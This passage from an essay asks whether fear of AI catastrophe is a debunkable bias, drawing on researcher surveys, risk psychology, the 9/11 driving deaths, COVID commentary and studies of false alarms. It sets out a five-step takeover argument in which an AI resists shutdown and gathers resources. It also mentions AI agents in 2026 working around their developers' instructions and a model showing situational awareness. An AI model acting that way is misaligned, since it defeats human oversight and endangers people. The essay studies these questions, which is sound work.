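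Self-selection also affects who answers a survey. About 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied, and he acknowledges that those interested in safety may have been more likely to do so. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. People attending a Harvard event on the subject answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event began, their average estimate was 50.5 percent and their median was between 40 and 60 percent. The paper attributes the gap between them and the researchers partly to self-selection and partly to other differences, such as the time between the surveys and a change in the wording.

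The researchers in Grace's survey were not recruited from the audience of a talk about extinction, so a distortion of that size is unlikely. Even if researchers who gave at least 10 percent were twice as likely to respond as the others, a reported half would correspond to a true figure of one third, which is still far too many to dismiss as a few anxious people.

Self-selection is also different from dread. People may take up AI safety because they are frightened or because they think the arguments are good, and both groups will know the vocabulary and express concern.

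Field also found that experts who wanted AI that could outdo the best human scientists "soon" tended to agree that people can always switch a misbehaving AI off, averaging 3.4 out of 5, while those who thought nobody should ever build such AI averaged 1.8. The affect heuristic could explain this if the second group disliked the idea of superhuman AI and therefore thought it uncontrollable. But their belief could also have come first, since a person who has concluded that nobody could switch such an AI off has an excellent reason not to want it built.

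### Testing a motive

Critics have proposed causes other than fear. One proposal is that AI companies warn of extinction for commercial reasons, and Alexander's reply to it shows how to test such a claim. He distinguishes several versions. The companies may want to make their products sound powerful, or they may want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is that they want the government to decide that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI.

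Alexander argues that profit doesn't explain the warnings, since they aren't rare among people who have nothing to gain from them. He cites the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which most of the researchers had no company affiliation. He also cites people who gave up money to issue a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

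Alexander then points out that in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long recorded discussion with Yudkowsky and others about what to do about AI risk. His belief therefore can't have come from either company, and Alexander says Amodei didn't work in the technology industry at all at the time.

The evidence has some weak points. Alexander says that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those at the big companies, but the survey figures he gives don't compare the two groups. Hinton is an imperfect example of an outsider, because he worked at Google until he quit to speak about the danger. Field's survey allows a rough comparison, which also goes against the charge. Participants who worked in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, by 3.57 to 3.27. But the survey included few industry participants,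 and ordinary engineers don't decide what their companies tell Congress.

Even with perfect data, the test can't rule out that the motive affects what some people say. Finding the belief in people without the motive shows only that the motive isn't necessary for the belief. Amodei could have formed his view honestly in 2013, and his company could find it profitable to repeat that view now. Alexander calls all the commercial stories "clearly false", which is fair if they are meant to explain why people believe in the danger, but too strong if they are meant to explain companies' public statements.

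A critic who blames dread should accept the same test. He would have to look for people who expect a catastrophe but don't dread it, and for people who expected it before they began to dread it. The polls suggest that many members of the public expect a catastrophe without dreading it, although they may not believe it very firmly. To find people whose belief came before their dread, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly over several years. Changes in the programmer's opinion and mood might then show which tended to come first, although something else could still have caused both.

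### The people who build it

The affect heuristic does not easily explain why some staff at AI companies fear catastrophe. They chose to build the technology, many use it all day, and they often own shares that rise with its success. If people rate a technology's risks lower when they like it, these staff should rate AI's risks low. Yet Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as SmarterArticles reports. He put the chance at above 10 percent within a decade. Coxon told the BBC that people building AI were "genuinely frightened", that colleagues were making plans in case things went wrong, and that some had looked at rural property.

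These views would be hard to explain by a dislike of AI. Dread is a more plausible explanation, because Coxon's colleagues have plenty of it if he is right. The question is again whether the dread came before the belief. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, that is, for getting an AI far more capable than people to do what people want. An engineer who became frightened after learning this would be like the patient who is afraid because of her diagnosis. Outsiders know less about the company's work than such an engineer does, so they can't easily judge whether the engineer's fear is proportionate.

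These reports are limited evidence. Coxon was speaking for his colleagues, and his remarks could describe a few of them or most. Those who looked at rural property may have had in mind a disaster short of human extinction, since a house in the country would be more useful in that case. People at these companies also talk to one another every day. If fear has spread from one colleague to another, the fear of fifty may be little stronger as evidence than the fear of one. The same was true of the ten programmers, since a single film could have alarmed them all.

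Selection also matters here, because Amodei was discussing the danger years before he helped found Anthropic, and a company with such a leader probably attracts people who already share his concern. Some of its staff may have been frightened when they arrived, and others may have become frightened at work. A company could begin to tell these groups apart by asking new employees on their first day how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they dread it, and again after a year of working with the models.

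## Is fear a poor guide to danger?

If a company ran this survey and found that many of its staff had dreaded a catastrophe before they expected one, a debunker would have good evidence for his causal premise. He would still have to show that their dread was off-track, meaning that it would have arisen whether or not a catastrophe was likely. Psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars have long argued about how well fear tracks danger, mostly in relation to nuclear power, chemicals and terrorism.

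### Sunstein's case

People can feel fear when there is no danger. When researchers electrically stimulate the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, people report foreboding and say they feel as if someone were chasing them. Sunstein mentions this research but doesn't base his argument on it, because he thinks that human fear usually depends on thought. For example, someone has to believe that pesticides are harmful before she can be afraid of them. He argues instead that very frightened people neglect probability, while experts pay attention to it because they mostly count the lives at stake.

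Frightened voters can also push governments into harmful mistakes. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) give the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An official commission expected the radiation leak to cause less than one case of cancer. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided nuclear disaster, came out the same month, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein say the accident turned the public so strongly against nuclear power that construction of new nuclear plants in the United States stopped for 30 years. Utilities instead built coal and oil plants, whose air pollution surely harmed many more people.

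Fear may explain less of this than they suggest. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, point out that the nuclear industry was in trouble well before the accident. By September 1974, utilities had delayed 57 of their 191 nuclear projects by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and canceled nine. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Public opposition played a part, but anyone who attributes 30 years without new plants to fear needs to rule out borrowing costs as the explanation.

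Even when people neglect probability, they aren't always too frightened. Suppose a man's concern about any frightening danger stays at the level that would suit a 10 percent chance. He is ten times too concerned if the true chance is 1 percent, but only a sixth as concerned as he should be if it is 60 percent. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that people who neglect probability will respond too little to likely dangers. So a critic who shows that someone's fear of AI ignores the odds has shown that the fear is a bad measure of the danger, but he can't say whether it is too high or too low until he knows the odds himself.

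### What else a feeling might pick up

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who did much of the research on the affect heuristic, thinks it can be useful as well as misleading. In his view, feelings carry information, and people relied on them to avoid danger long before anyone had a theory of probability. A driver who feels uneasy behind a swerving truck can drop back without estimating the chance of a crash.

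The driver's unease is useful because she has seen a lot of trucks. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so any unease about one must come from experience of something else, such as other technologies or films. Slovic's defense therefore offers only limited support for the fear of AI. It offers more support for the unease of an engineer who has spent years watching AI systems find ways around their instructions, because her unease may reflect many observations she can't easily list. But she has learned from small failures, and part of the dispute is whether these could grow into a catastrophe.

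The philosopher Sabine Roeser defends emotions on different grounds. She argues that they can reveal moral features of a risk that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether the people exposed to it consented and whether those who profit from it also bear it. On this view, people in the experiments may have reacted more strongly to nuclear waste than to radon because somebody is responsible for the waste, while radon seeps into basements naturally. This might also explain why a tenfold difference in probability mattered so little with the waste. A woman who objects to strangers risking her life may object almost as much when the chance of death is one in a million as when it is one in 100,000.

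Sunstein concedes that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. He insists only that people think less clearly than the experts when they focus on how bad an outcome is and not on how likely it is.

With AI, both of them could be right. A woman who is angry that a few companies are risking everyone's lives without asking may have noticed something true and important about the companies. But her anger isn't evidence that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent rather than 0.2 percent. A debunker who doubts her estimate can accept everything Roeser says, as long as he doesn't also claim that she has nothing to object to.

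The legal scholar Dan Kahan led a more political attack on Sunstein, who had proposed in *Laws of Fear* (2005) giving more power over risk to expert agencies protected from political pressure. According to the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Sunstein's book blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and expected the agencies' experts to think more slowly and carefully. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) answered in *Fear of Democracy* that people's judgments of risk often express their cultural values. On this view, someone who distrusts big business may find nuclear power dangerous partly because she dislikes the kind of society that goes with it. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) added that cultural outlooks influence experts too, and that anyone committed to democracy can't simply dismiss the public's fears as products of "bounded rationality",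 the limits on people's ability to think things through.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that these cultural differences themselves result from bounded rationality. He gives social influence as one cause. If people take their fears from those around them, a whole community can be afraid of the wrong thing.

Kahan's account doesn't make fear a better measure of danger. If someone expects AI to kill everyone because she dislikes the billionaires who are building it, she would expect this however safe their machines were. She may still deserve a say in what they build, but her estimate doesn't track the danger. However, a debunker who uses Kahan's account can't contrast a biased public with neutral experts, because the account applies to experts too.

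### Too frightened compared with what?

Calling a fear excessive means comparing it with the danger. Psychologists can measure how frightened people are, but someone also has to say how large the danger is. In an experiment, the researchers can state the risk themselves, as Sunstein did when he told students the cancer risk from arsenic.

Outside the laboratory, even an ordinary danger can be hard to measure. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe how researchers estimate the risk from a suspected carcinogen by giving very high doses to a few hundred mice, then extrapolating from high doses to low ones and from mice to people. One researcher may estimate a risk of one in a million, while another estimates one in 10,000. Suppose a woman behaves as though the risk were one in 20,000. She is fifty times too worried if the first researcher is right, and half as worried as she should be if the second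 is.

The size of the danger from AI is itself in dispute. If a critic says that Alexander's estimate of at least one in five must come from dread because the true chance is tiny, he can't then cite that dread as evidence that the chance is tiny. That argument would be circular, and Vavova's independence requirement rules it out.

A skeptic can avoid circular reasoning by claiming only that the fear is *insensitive* to danger, which can be shown without knowing how large the danger is. The skeptic could show that people stay equally afraid as the evidence changes, or that a film about a shipwreck makes them more afraid of AI. Either result would be a reason to ignore the fear, but wouldn't show that the fear was too great.

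### Driving instead of flying

Critics can safely call a fear excessive when there is a good record of the danger, as there is with flying. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many Americans avoided planes. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites research in which driving 12 miles carried about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. He reasoned that if people who were afraid to fly drove instead, more people should have died on the roads.

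In October 2001, the month after the September 11 attacks, passengers flew 20 percent fewer miles than a year earlier, and in December they flew 12 percent fewer. Before the attacks, Americans had been driving 0.9 percent more than in the previous year, but the increase grew to about 3 percent in the twelve months afterward. On rural interstates, where people make long trips, it was 5.2 percent in the first three months. Each of the twelve months had more fatal crashes than the average for that month from 1996 to 2000. Gigerenzer calculated that there were 1,505 extra fatal crashes, after allowing for a slight rise that had begun before the attacks. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 people he counts as having died on the four hijacked planes.

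He called this an estimate, since no records show who drove because they were afraid to fly. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply to his earlier paper of the same title, objected that his design couldn't test his hypothesis. It asked whether he had committed the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole population. The people who died on the roads may not have been those who had given up flying.

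Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, describe how Su and colleagues continued the dispute by pointing out that Americans had long been driving about 2.9 percent more each year, so the increase after the attacks was not unusual. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where citations involving alcohol or drugs also rose. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse. If so, the attacks still caused road deaths, but not because people had chosen the more dangerous way to travel.

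Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier then compared the states. Driving had increased most in states with more miles of highway per person, and deaths had increased with driving instead of with closeness to New York. This fits a switch from planes to cars better than it fits stress. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, also found a substantial effect after controlling for time trends, weather and road conditions. They attributed 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001 to travelers' response to the attacks, and as many as 2,300 deaths in all. Gigerenzer had first estimated 353 deaths in all of October through December, so even the researchers who found an effect disagree considerably about its size.

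People's motive for driving instead of flying is also uncertain. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that airport security could lead people to drive. Someone who drives to avoid a two-hour line isn't neglecting probability, although she takes the same risk on the road as someone who drives out of fear.

Fear doesn't always lead people into greater danger. After bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they didn't drive more and road deaths didn't rise. By contrast, Ayton and colleagues found that after the London bombings of July 2005, people made 7.1 percent fewer Underground journeys and 10.6 percent more bicycle journeys than expected. In the second half of the year there were 214 more cycling casualties than expected. Most were presumably injuries, since an average of only 16 London cyclists a year died in that period.

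Overall, the evidence suggests that some Americans died because they or others were afraid to fly. The conclusion that fearful travelers misjudged the danger rests on comparing the death rates of planes and cars, not on any theory about their emotions. That conclusion was less secure in the first weeks after the attacks, when no one could predict from past accident rates whether hijackers would strike again. As months passed without another attack, travelers had less and less reason to think that flying had become more dangerous than driving.

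### The coronavirus column

In early 2020, several experts made a similar diagnosis of people who feared the new coronavirus. *Don't trust the psychologists on coronavirus* (Ritchie, 2020) collects their articles. Gigerenzer's appeared on March 12, the day after Italy announced its 827th death from the virus. He compared the pandemic with terrorist attacks, which kill relatively few people but get a lot of attention, and with the 2009 swine flu, which frightened Europeans but killed few of them.

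Sunstein had made a more detailed diagnosis on February 28, in Bloomberg Opinion's *Coronavirus panic caused by probability neglect*. He conceded at the start that "no one can specify the magnitude of the threat", but then wrote that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be" and exaggerated their personal risk. He thought the best explanation was probability neglect. He predicted that unless the disease was contained soon, it would cause much more fear, and more economic and social disruption, than the actual risk warranted. He wanted officials to calm people by telling them how low the risk was.

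A post on UnHerd asked how Sunstein could call the fear exaggerated if nobody could specify the threat. He has a partial defense, because his column says that "as of now" most people in North America and Europe don't need to worry much about catching the disease. A man in Ohio could have known he was unlikely to catch it that week without knowing how far it would spread, and he may well have worried too much about his next trip to the supermarket.

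The prediction is harder to defend because it is about what would happen if the disease was not contained. In that case, the risk could grow very quickly. A risk that doubles every three days is more than 600 times as large after four weeks. To say that people's fear would exceed even that risk, Sunstein needed some idea of how large it would become, and he had just said that nobody knew.

His evidence for the psychological claim was Rottenstreich and Hsee's electric shock experiment. Ritchie notes that its 156 participants were all undergraduates, and that an imaginary shock has little to do with a global pandemic. The column offers a possible explanation of people's fear of the virus but doesn't test it, because it gives no data on how frightened they were, how likely they thought they were to catch it, or whether their fear changed with that likelihood.

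By March 31, when Ritchie's article appeared, Italy had more than 10,000 deaths and Spain nearly 6,000, and New York City was setting up makeshift morgues. By then Sunstein had published a second column in Bloomberg Opinion, *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful*. He cited one estimate that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths over seven months, and another that a stricter version would bring net benefits of about $5 trillion. He now thought that extensive precautions were "amply justified", even at great economic cost.

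Sunstein deserves credit for following the new estimates, which had come out within the previous few days. In his March column he compared the precautions with figures for the danger, but in February he had judged people's fear without any such figures. Ritchie also complains that the March column doesn't mention the February one.

The outbreak surprised calm people who were only trying to forecast it. On February 20, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave a 3 percent chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. After two weeks they saw no reason to change their minds. They were too confident, but their forecast was about the virus, so they could learn from each day's case count that they were wrong. Sunstein's explanation was harder to correct using case counts, because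 someone who believed it could treat any new alarm as more probability neglect.

The frightened people may not have judged the virus well either. Europeans were also frightened in 2009, when the danger turned out to be much smaller. If the same people were equally afraid both times, Gigerenzer's comparison with 2009 gave good reason to ignore their fear, but no reason to expect another mild disease.

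Some researchers still thought that fear had done harm. Chakraborty (2020) argued in *How Risk Perceptions, Not Evidence, Have Driven Harmful Policies on COVID-19* that the disease had all the features that lead ordinary people to misjudge a risk. Even a very deadly disease can provoke some bad policies, so they may be right about particular measures. To show this, a critic would have to compare the harm each measure caused with the harm it prevented.

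Ritchie points out that psychologists could as easily have cited biases in the other direction, such as people's difficulty in grasping exponential growth. He wonders whether the experts overlooked these biases because of a bias of their own, but admits this is speculation. He quotes the psychologist Stefan Schubert, who thinks it is too easy to make up a story about people being biased one way or the other. Schubert's advice about any possible danger X is that "We should mostly look at X itself."

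### When nobody knows the odds

In 2002, Sunstein had already made an exception that bears on AI. A footnote in *Probability Neglect* distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Under uncertainty, he wrote, people "might do well to focus on the worst case", so the behavior he calls probability neglect may be sensible in those cases.

In 2024, he applied this distinction to AI. He asked whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and suggested that nobody has a good basis for an answer. People who base probabilities on how often something has happened can't do so here, and he doubted that anyone else could do much better. He discussed the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone following this rule would accept a great deal of inconvenience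 to prevent an AI catastrophe, however unlikely.

Sunstein doesn't think people should always follow maximin. A society that paid to eliminate every conceivable disaster would become poor, and eliminating the worst outcomes of AI could mean giving up enormous benefits. He also thinks complete uncertainty is rare, because people can often at least put a probability within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. He finds the rule most attractive when the worst outcome is far worse than the alternatives and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. He concludes that strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability can be reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

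So Sunstein's work gives little support to a critic who dismisses concern about AI as probability neglect. It doesn't support Alexander's estimate of one in five either. If there is no good basis for any number, his is as doubtful as a critic's one in a million. The worst case can justify precautions even if it gives us no reason to expect a catastrophe.

### Counting false alarms

A critic who can't measure the danger from AI could still discount the alarm about it if most other alarms had been false. But the record in health and environmental regulation seems to favor the people raising the alarm. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases that someone had called false alarms and judged that only four of them were.

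Hansen and Tickner report that the researchers looked for cases by searching publications and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few publications. The researchers then compared each case with scientific reviews, starting with those from international bodies such as the World Health Organization. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the risk wasn't there.

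One of the four was the 1976 swine flu. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, which led to some deaths, and the epidemic never came. The other three were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the American authorities' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra corn planted in 1971 against a blight that didn't return.

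The officials of 1976 were afraid, but they also had reasons to expect an epidemic. As far as they knew, every new flu strain had caused a major one, and vaccines had come too late in 1957 and 1968. The memory of 1918 was frightening, but it was also relevant evidence. The vaccination program turned out to be unnecessary, but a psychologist who blamed it on dread might still have been wrong about why it happened.

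In about a third of the 88 cases, the researchers decided that the risk was real. In another third, they thought the evidence was still unsettled, as with the long-term effects of mobile phones. In the rest, regulators had never acted, or the critics had considered only some of the possible harms, or the dispute was about a measure that reduced one risk but increased another.

Four out of 88 is about 5 percent, but this isn't the rate at which alarms in general are false, because the researchers looked only at alarms that critics had called false. They left out warnings that everyone accepts, such as those about asbestos, and any false alarms that no critic had written about. Alarms that critics call false should turn out to be false unusually often, so finding only four suggests that these critics often complained too soon.

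However, the low number also depends on how a false alarm is defined. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism doesn't count as one, because regulators went on recommending the vaccine. Yet large studies found no link, and many British parents had refused it for their children. This makes it one of the most useful cases on the list for judging whether fear is a good guide to danger. Including the unsettled cases also lowers the percentage. Without them, there are four false alarms and roughly 29 real risks, so about one in eight was false.

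Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected that the researchers had used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. The study also can't detect exaggerated fears of real risks, which are what most critics mean by excessive fear. For example, the researchers classified acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although most forests were not known to have suffered. Someone who had feared for every forest in the country would have greatly exaggerated a real risk.

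Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that authorities ignored, and that fear of raising a false alarm shouldn't stop governments from taking precautions. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that someone who calls an alarm false should first check whether scientists have settled the question.

We can't simply apply this rate to AI. The study concerns decisions by regulators, who usually had some scientific evidence before they acted, so it offers little evidence about fears that spread among the public. Most of the alarms were about particular substances or technologies whose effects scientists could study while people went on using them. An AI catastrophe would be a single, unprecedented event, and by definition nobody could recover from it and adjust the regulations.

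The study also can't provide a likelihood ratio for fear, because it lists only alarms and so omits both dangers that nobody feared and harmless products that nobody worried about.

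## Do the arguments for AI catastrophe survive if the fear is discounted?

Suppose a critic shows that the programmer's dread came before her belief, and that a harmless technology would have frightened her just as much. He still can't conclude that her belief is unjustified until he has addressed her independent support for it, which will probably be an argument.

### The argument without the fear

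Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarize the most prominent argument before they assess three objections to worrying about it. Reduced to five steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. People will build AI systems that are far more capable than people.
2. At least one of these systems will have goals that differ from what its makers wanted.
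3. It will try to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.
4. People will fail to correct or stop it.
5. The result will be human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control.

The second step rests on how hard it is to specify exactly what we want. Swoboda and colleagues use the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Pinker mentions the same story to explain where the fear comes from. The third step is instrumental convergence. The usual argument for the fourth is that a system able to improve itself might quickly become much more intelligent than people, and could then anticipate whatever they tried.

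Any of these five steps may be false, but none of them is about how anyone feels. If all five are true, there will be a catastrophe, and if people turn out to be able to correct such a system, the argument fails. Both hold whether the argument's supporters are anxious or calm.

Observations also support some of the steps. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) discussed Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, the company he cofounded. Anthropic's published report on the model showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, and Clark wrote that the model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He compared this to staring in the dark at a pile of clothes on a chair and seeing it begin to move. The test results are still evidence even if a reader disregards that comparison.

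In 2026 people had more evidence to consider, because AI agents misbehaved in ways their developers hadn't intended. Someone who came to expect a catastrophe after reading about this had a reason besides dread, though people dispute how good a reason it is. A believer may see the misbehavior as a small example of the argument's second and third steps. A skeptic may answer that engineers found it and could stop it, so it doesn't support the fourth.

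### How a mood could change the answer

A careful debunker can grant that the steps in these arguments aren't about feelings, but reply that somebody still has to judge how likely each step is, and that feelings may affect those judgments.

As an invented example, suppose the programmer gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance of being true if the steps before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. A calmer colleague who gives each step 60 percent gets about 8 percent. Neither can look up the right number for any step, and their moderate disagreement about each one makes the programmer's final estimate about four times her colleague's.

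People who estimate five things will usually guess too high on some and too low on others, and these errors partly cancel. A mood can distort the result more because it may push every estimate in the same direction. Either a good or a bad mood could do this, so we can't tell from the example whether 33 or 8 percent is closer to the truth.

The programmer might not notice any of this. Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, draws on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's account of rationalization, in which people who are motivated to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories selectively for supporting evidence and don't realize that their goal has biased them. But Joshi thinks most people couldn't get themselves to believe the earth is flat even for a billion dollars. Rationalization works best on complicated questions with something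 to be said on each side, such as which of two economic policies is better. Most of the five steps are questions of this kind.

Kunda's account concerns conclusions people are motivated to reach, and hardly anyone wants a machine to kill them. But the programmer may still be motivated to believe that one will, either to make sense of her fear or to agree with her friends.

Joshi is mainly interested in agreement with friends. He thinks people are likely to adopt their community's beliefs under three conditions: being wrong does them little personal harm, the community watches what they believe, and the evidence is too complex to check easily. He applies this to politics and religion. His account fits some believers in AI catastrophe better than others. A researcher whose friends and employer all expect a catastrophe would find it awkward to stop expecting one, but a nurse whose friends never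 discuss AI is under no such pressure. The first condition also doesn't hold for someone like Kokotajlo, who put his equity at risk to speak freely.

The anthropologist John Tooby, whom Joshi quotes, thinks that exaggerated beliefs, including alarmist ones, are especially good signs of loyalty because outsiders have no reason to express them. This might explain why some members of a worried group give extremely high estimates of the risk, but not why the group worries about AI in the first place.

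### What the five-step sum leaves out

Multiplying the percentages is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps are true, and people often judge each step on its own. Suppose the colleague thinks there is an even chance that advanced AI is both easy to build and hard to control. If it is, she considers each step 90 percent likely, and if it isn't, 30 percent. She would therefore put any single step at 60 percent, and multiplying five of those gives about 8 percent. But the chance of all five is about 30 percent, because the steps tend to be true or false together.

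Swoboda and colleagues describe another route to disaster, in which people use AI to create biological or chemical weapons. This route doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own. If two independent routes each had an 8 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is about 15 percent.

The estimate can also depend on whether the steps listed are things that must go wrong for catastrophe or things that must go right for survival. If survival requires five things to go right, and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival is 33 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 67 percent. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, has argued that multiplying steps produces biased estimates.

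In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) describes feeling social pressure to accept Soares's argument as settling the question. He preferred to give each way of seeing the problem some weight, though he leaned toward treating catastrophe as a chain of steps. If the people around him did treat the question as settled, their influence could have changed his answer more than a mood would, because it affected which calculation he used.

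A reader replying to his post quoted Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, on another possible distortion. Grace suspected that people thinking about AI risk treat any force greater than zero as though it were unlimited. If there is some pressure to build AI agents, for example, they assume that extremely capable agents will arrive almost at once. She called this a weak guess and possibly an unfair diagnosis. Still, the programmer can easily act on it by going back over her steps and asking how strong each force is.

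### Arguments that are too persuasive

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski thinks people should sometimes distrust an argument even when they find it compelling. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), he imagines visitors in funny robes who come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their arguments seem ironclad. The listener should believe the visitors if she considers only their arguments, which Cegłowski calls the inside view. On the outside view, she notices that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult.

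Cegłowski thinks that alarm about AI also looks bad to an outsider. He calls it a religion, with a godlike machine, an urgent mission, a need for money and several ways of living forever. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) made the same comparison almost ten years later.

His advice comes partly from experience. When he lived in Vermont, he listened to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also credits an essay by Scott Alexander, who noticed as a young man that crackpot histories kept convincing him even though they contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he couldn't trust his own judgment of such books.

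A reader this easily persuaded would find a bad argument just as convincing, so her feeling convinced is poor evidence that an argument is sound. She therefore has good reason to distrust her reaction to the five steps, and to Cegłowski, who is also very persuasive.

Other parts of his outside view have less to do with whether the belief is true. He complains that the belief makes people grandiose and encourages them to seek power, but a true belief could do the same. He also mocks the hope of colonizing the galaxy and the theory that we live in a simulation, neither of which appears in the five steps. The promise of eternal life might explain why people hope for a friendly superintelligence, but it doesn't explain as well why they expect an unfriendly one to kill them.

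Cegłowski lists direct objections before he turns to the outside view, and some of them concern particular steps of the argument. He doubts the second step because he thinks a complex mind would have complex motives, not just the goal of making paper clips. Against the fourth step, he points out that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, however much he knew about cats.

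He also begins with a fear that scientists dealt with directly. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and they didn't need to know how nervous the person who first raised the question was. But the physicists could rely on well-understood laws of nuclear reactions, and no comparable laws tell us whether people could correct a superintelligent machine. This makes it more tempting to judge the people who worry about such a machine.

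### Who makes the arguments

Sempere gives a more specific reason for distrust. A small, intelligent community has spent much time developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and he thinks no community has put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. Two years later, Swoboda and colleagues similarly found plenty of criticism in newspapers and blogs, but hardly any academic work that rigorously developed the case against existential risk.

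In a discussion that Sempere quotes, members of his forecasting group compared arguing for AI risk to Christian apologetics. People who find the case absurd when they first hear it will probably work on something else, so those who develop the arguments are mostly people who found them plausible from the beginning.

This can happen without anyone being frightened or dishonest. Suppose a thousand equally sensible people hear the five steps and arrive at estimates from almost zero to 90 percent, and only the fifty most worried make a career of the subject. Nearly everyone in a survey of the field would then be worried. The fifty might also sincerely believe that their side has the better arguments, because few of the other 950 wrote theirs down.

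Sempere describes how such a community could win over newcomers. Each newcomer has a different objection, and an experienced believer answers each one separately. Suppose ten newcomers have ten objections, any one of which would defeat the argument if it were right, and after the believer's answers each objection has a 10 percent chance of being right. All ten newcomers end up nearly convinced. But if the objections are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is right. None of the newcomers realizes this, because each has thought about only one objection.

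The same process could also favor a true belief. One of the forecasters recalled that defenders of evolution had built up similar resources for answering creationists. So the imbalance means only that a believer can't rely much on her side usually winning the argument.

A reader who replied to Sempere thought he had overstated the effect of selection. People had been debating the subject for a long time by 2023, and the reader doubted that they had missed a huge consideration. An imbalance of effort matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. This is reassuring if the critics' best arguments are already in print, but the forecasters suspected they weren't, because the people best placed to make them had lost interest and left.

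Selection doesn't require fear, but Sempere also offers some evidence that organizers used fear to recruit people. He quotes a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality, who said its workshops on clear thinking had a usually hidden purpose of "luring people into being scared about AI risk in a very particular way". This supports a debunker's causal premise better than a general theory of dread does, because it concerns particular people. But it is one person's account, and someone who attended workshops in 2013 and 2018 replied that neither had seemed dishonest. The account also doesn't apply to believers who never attended a workshop.

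After allowing for all this, Sempere still put the chance of doom at about 10 percent. He was arguing against estimates of 70 or 80 percent and above, including one from a person he had met who was 96 percent sure of doom by 2070. He also admitted that putting his unease into words might lead him to rationalize it.

### Could any evidence count against it?

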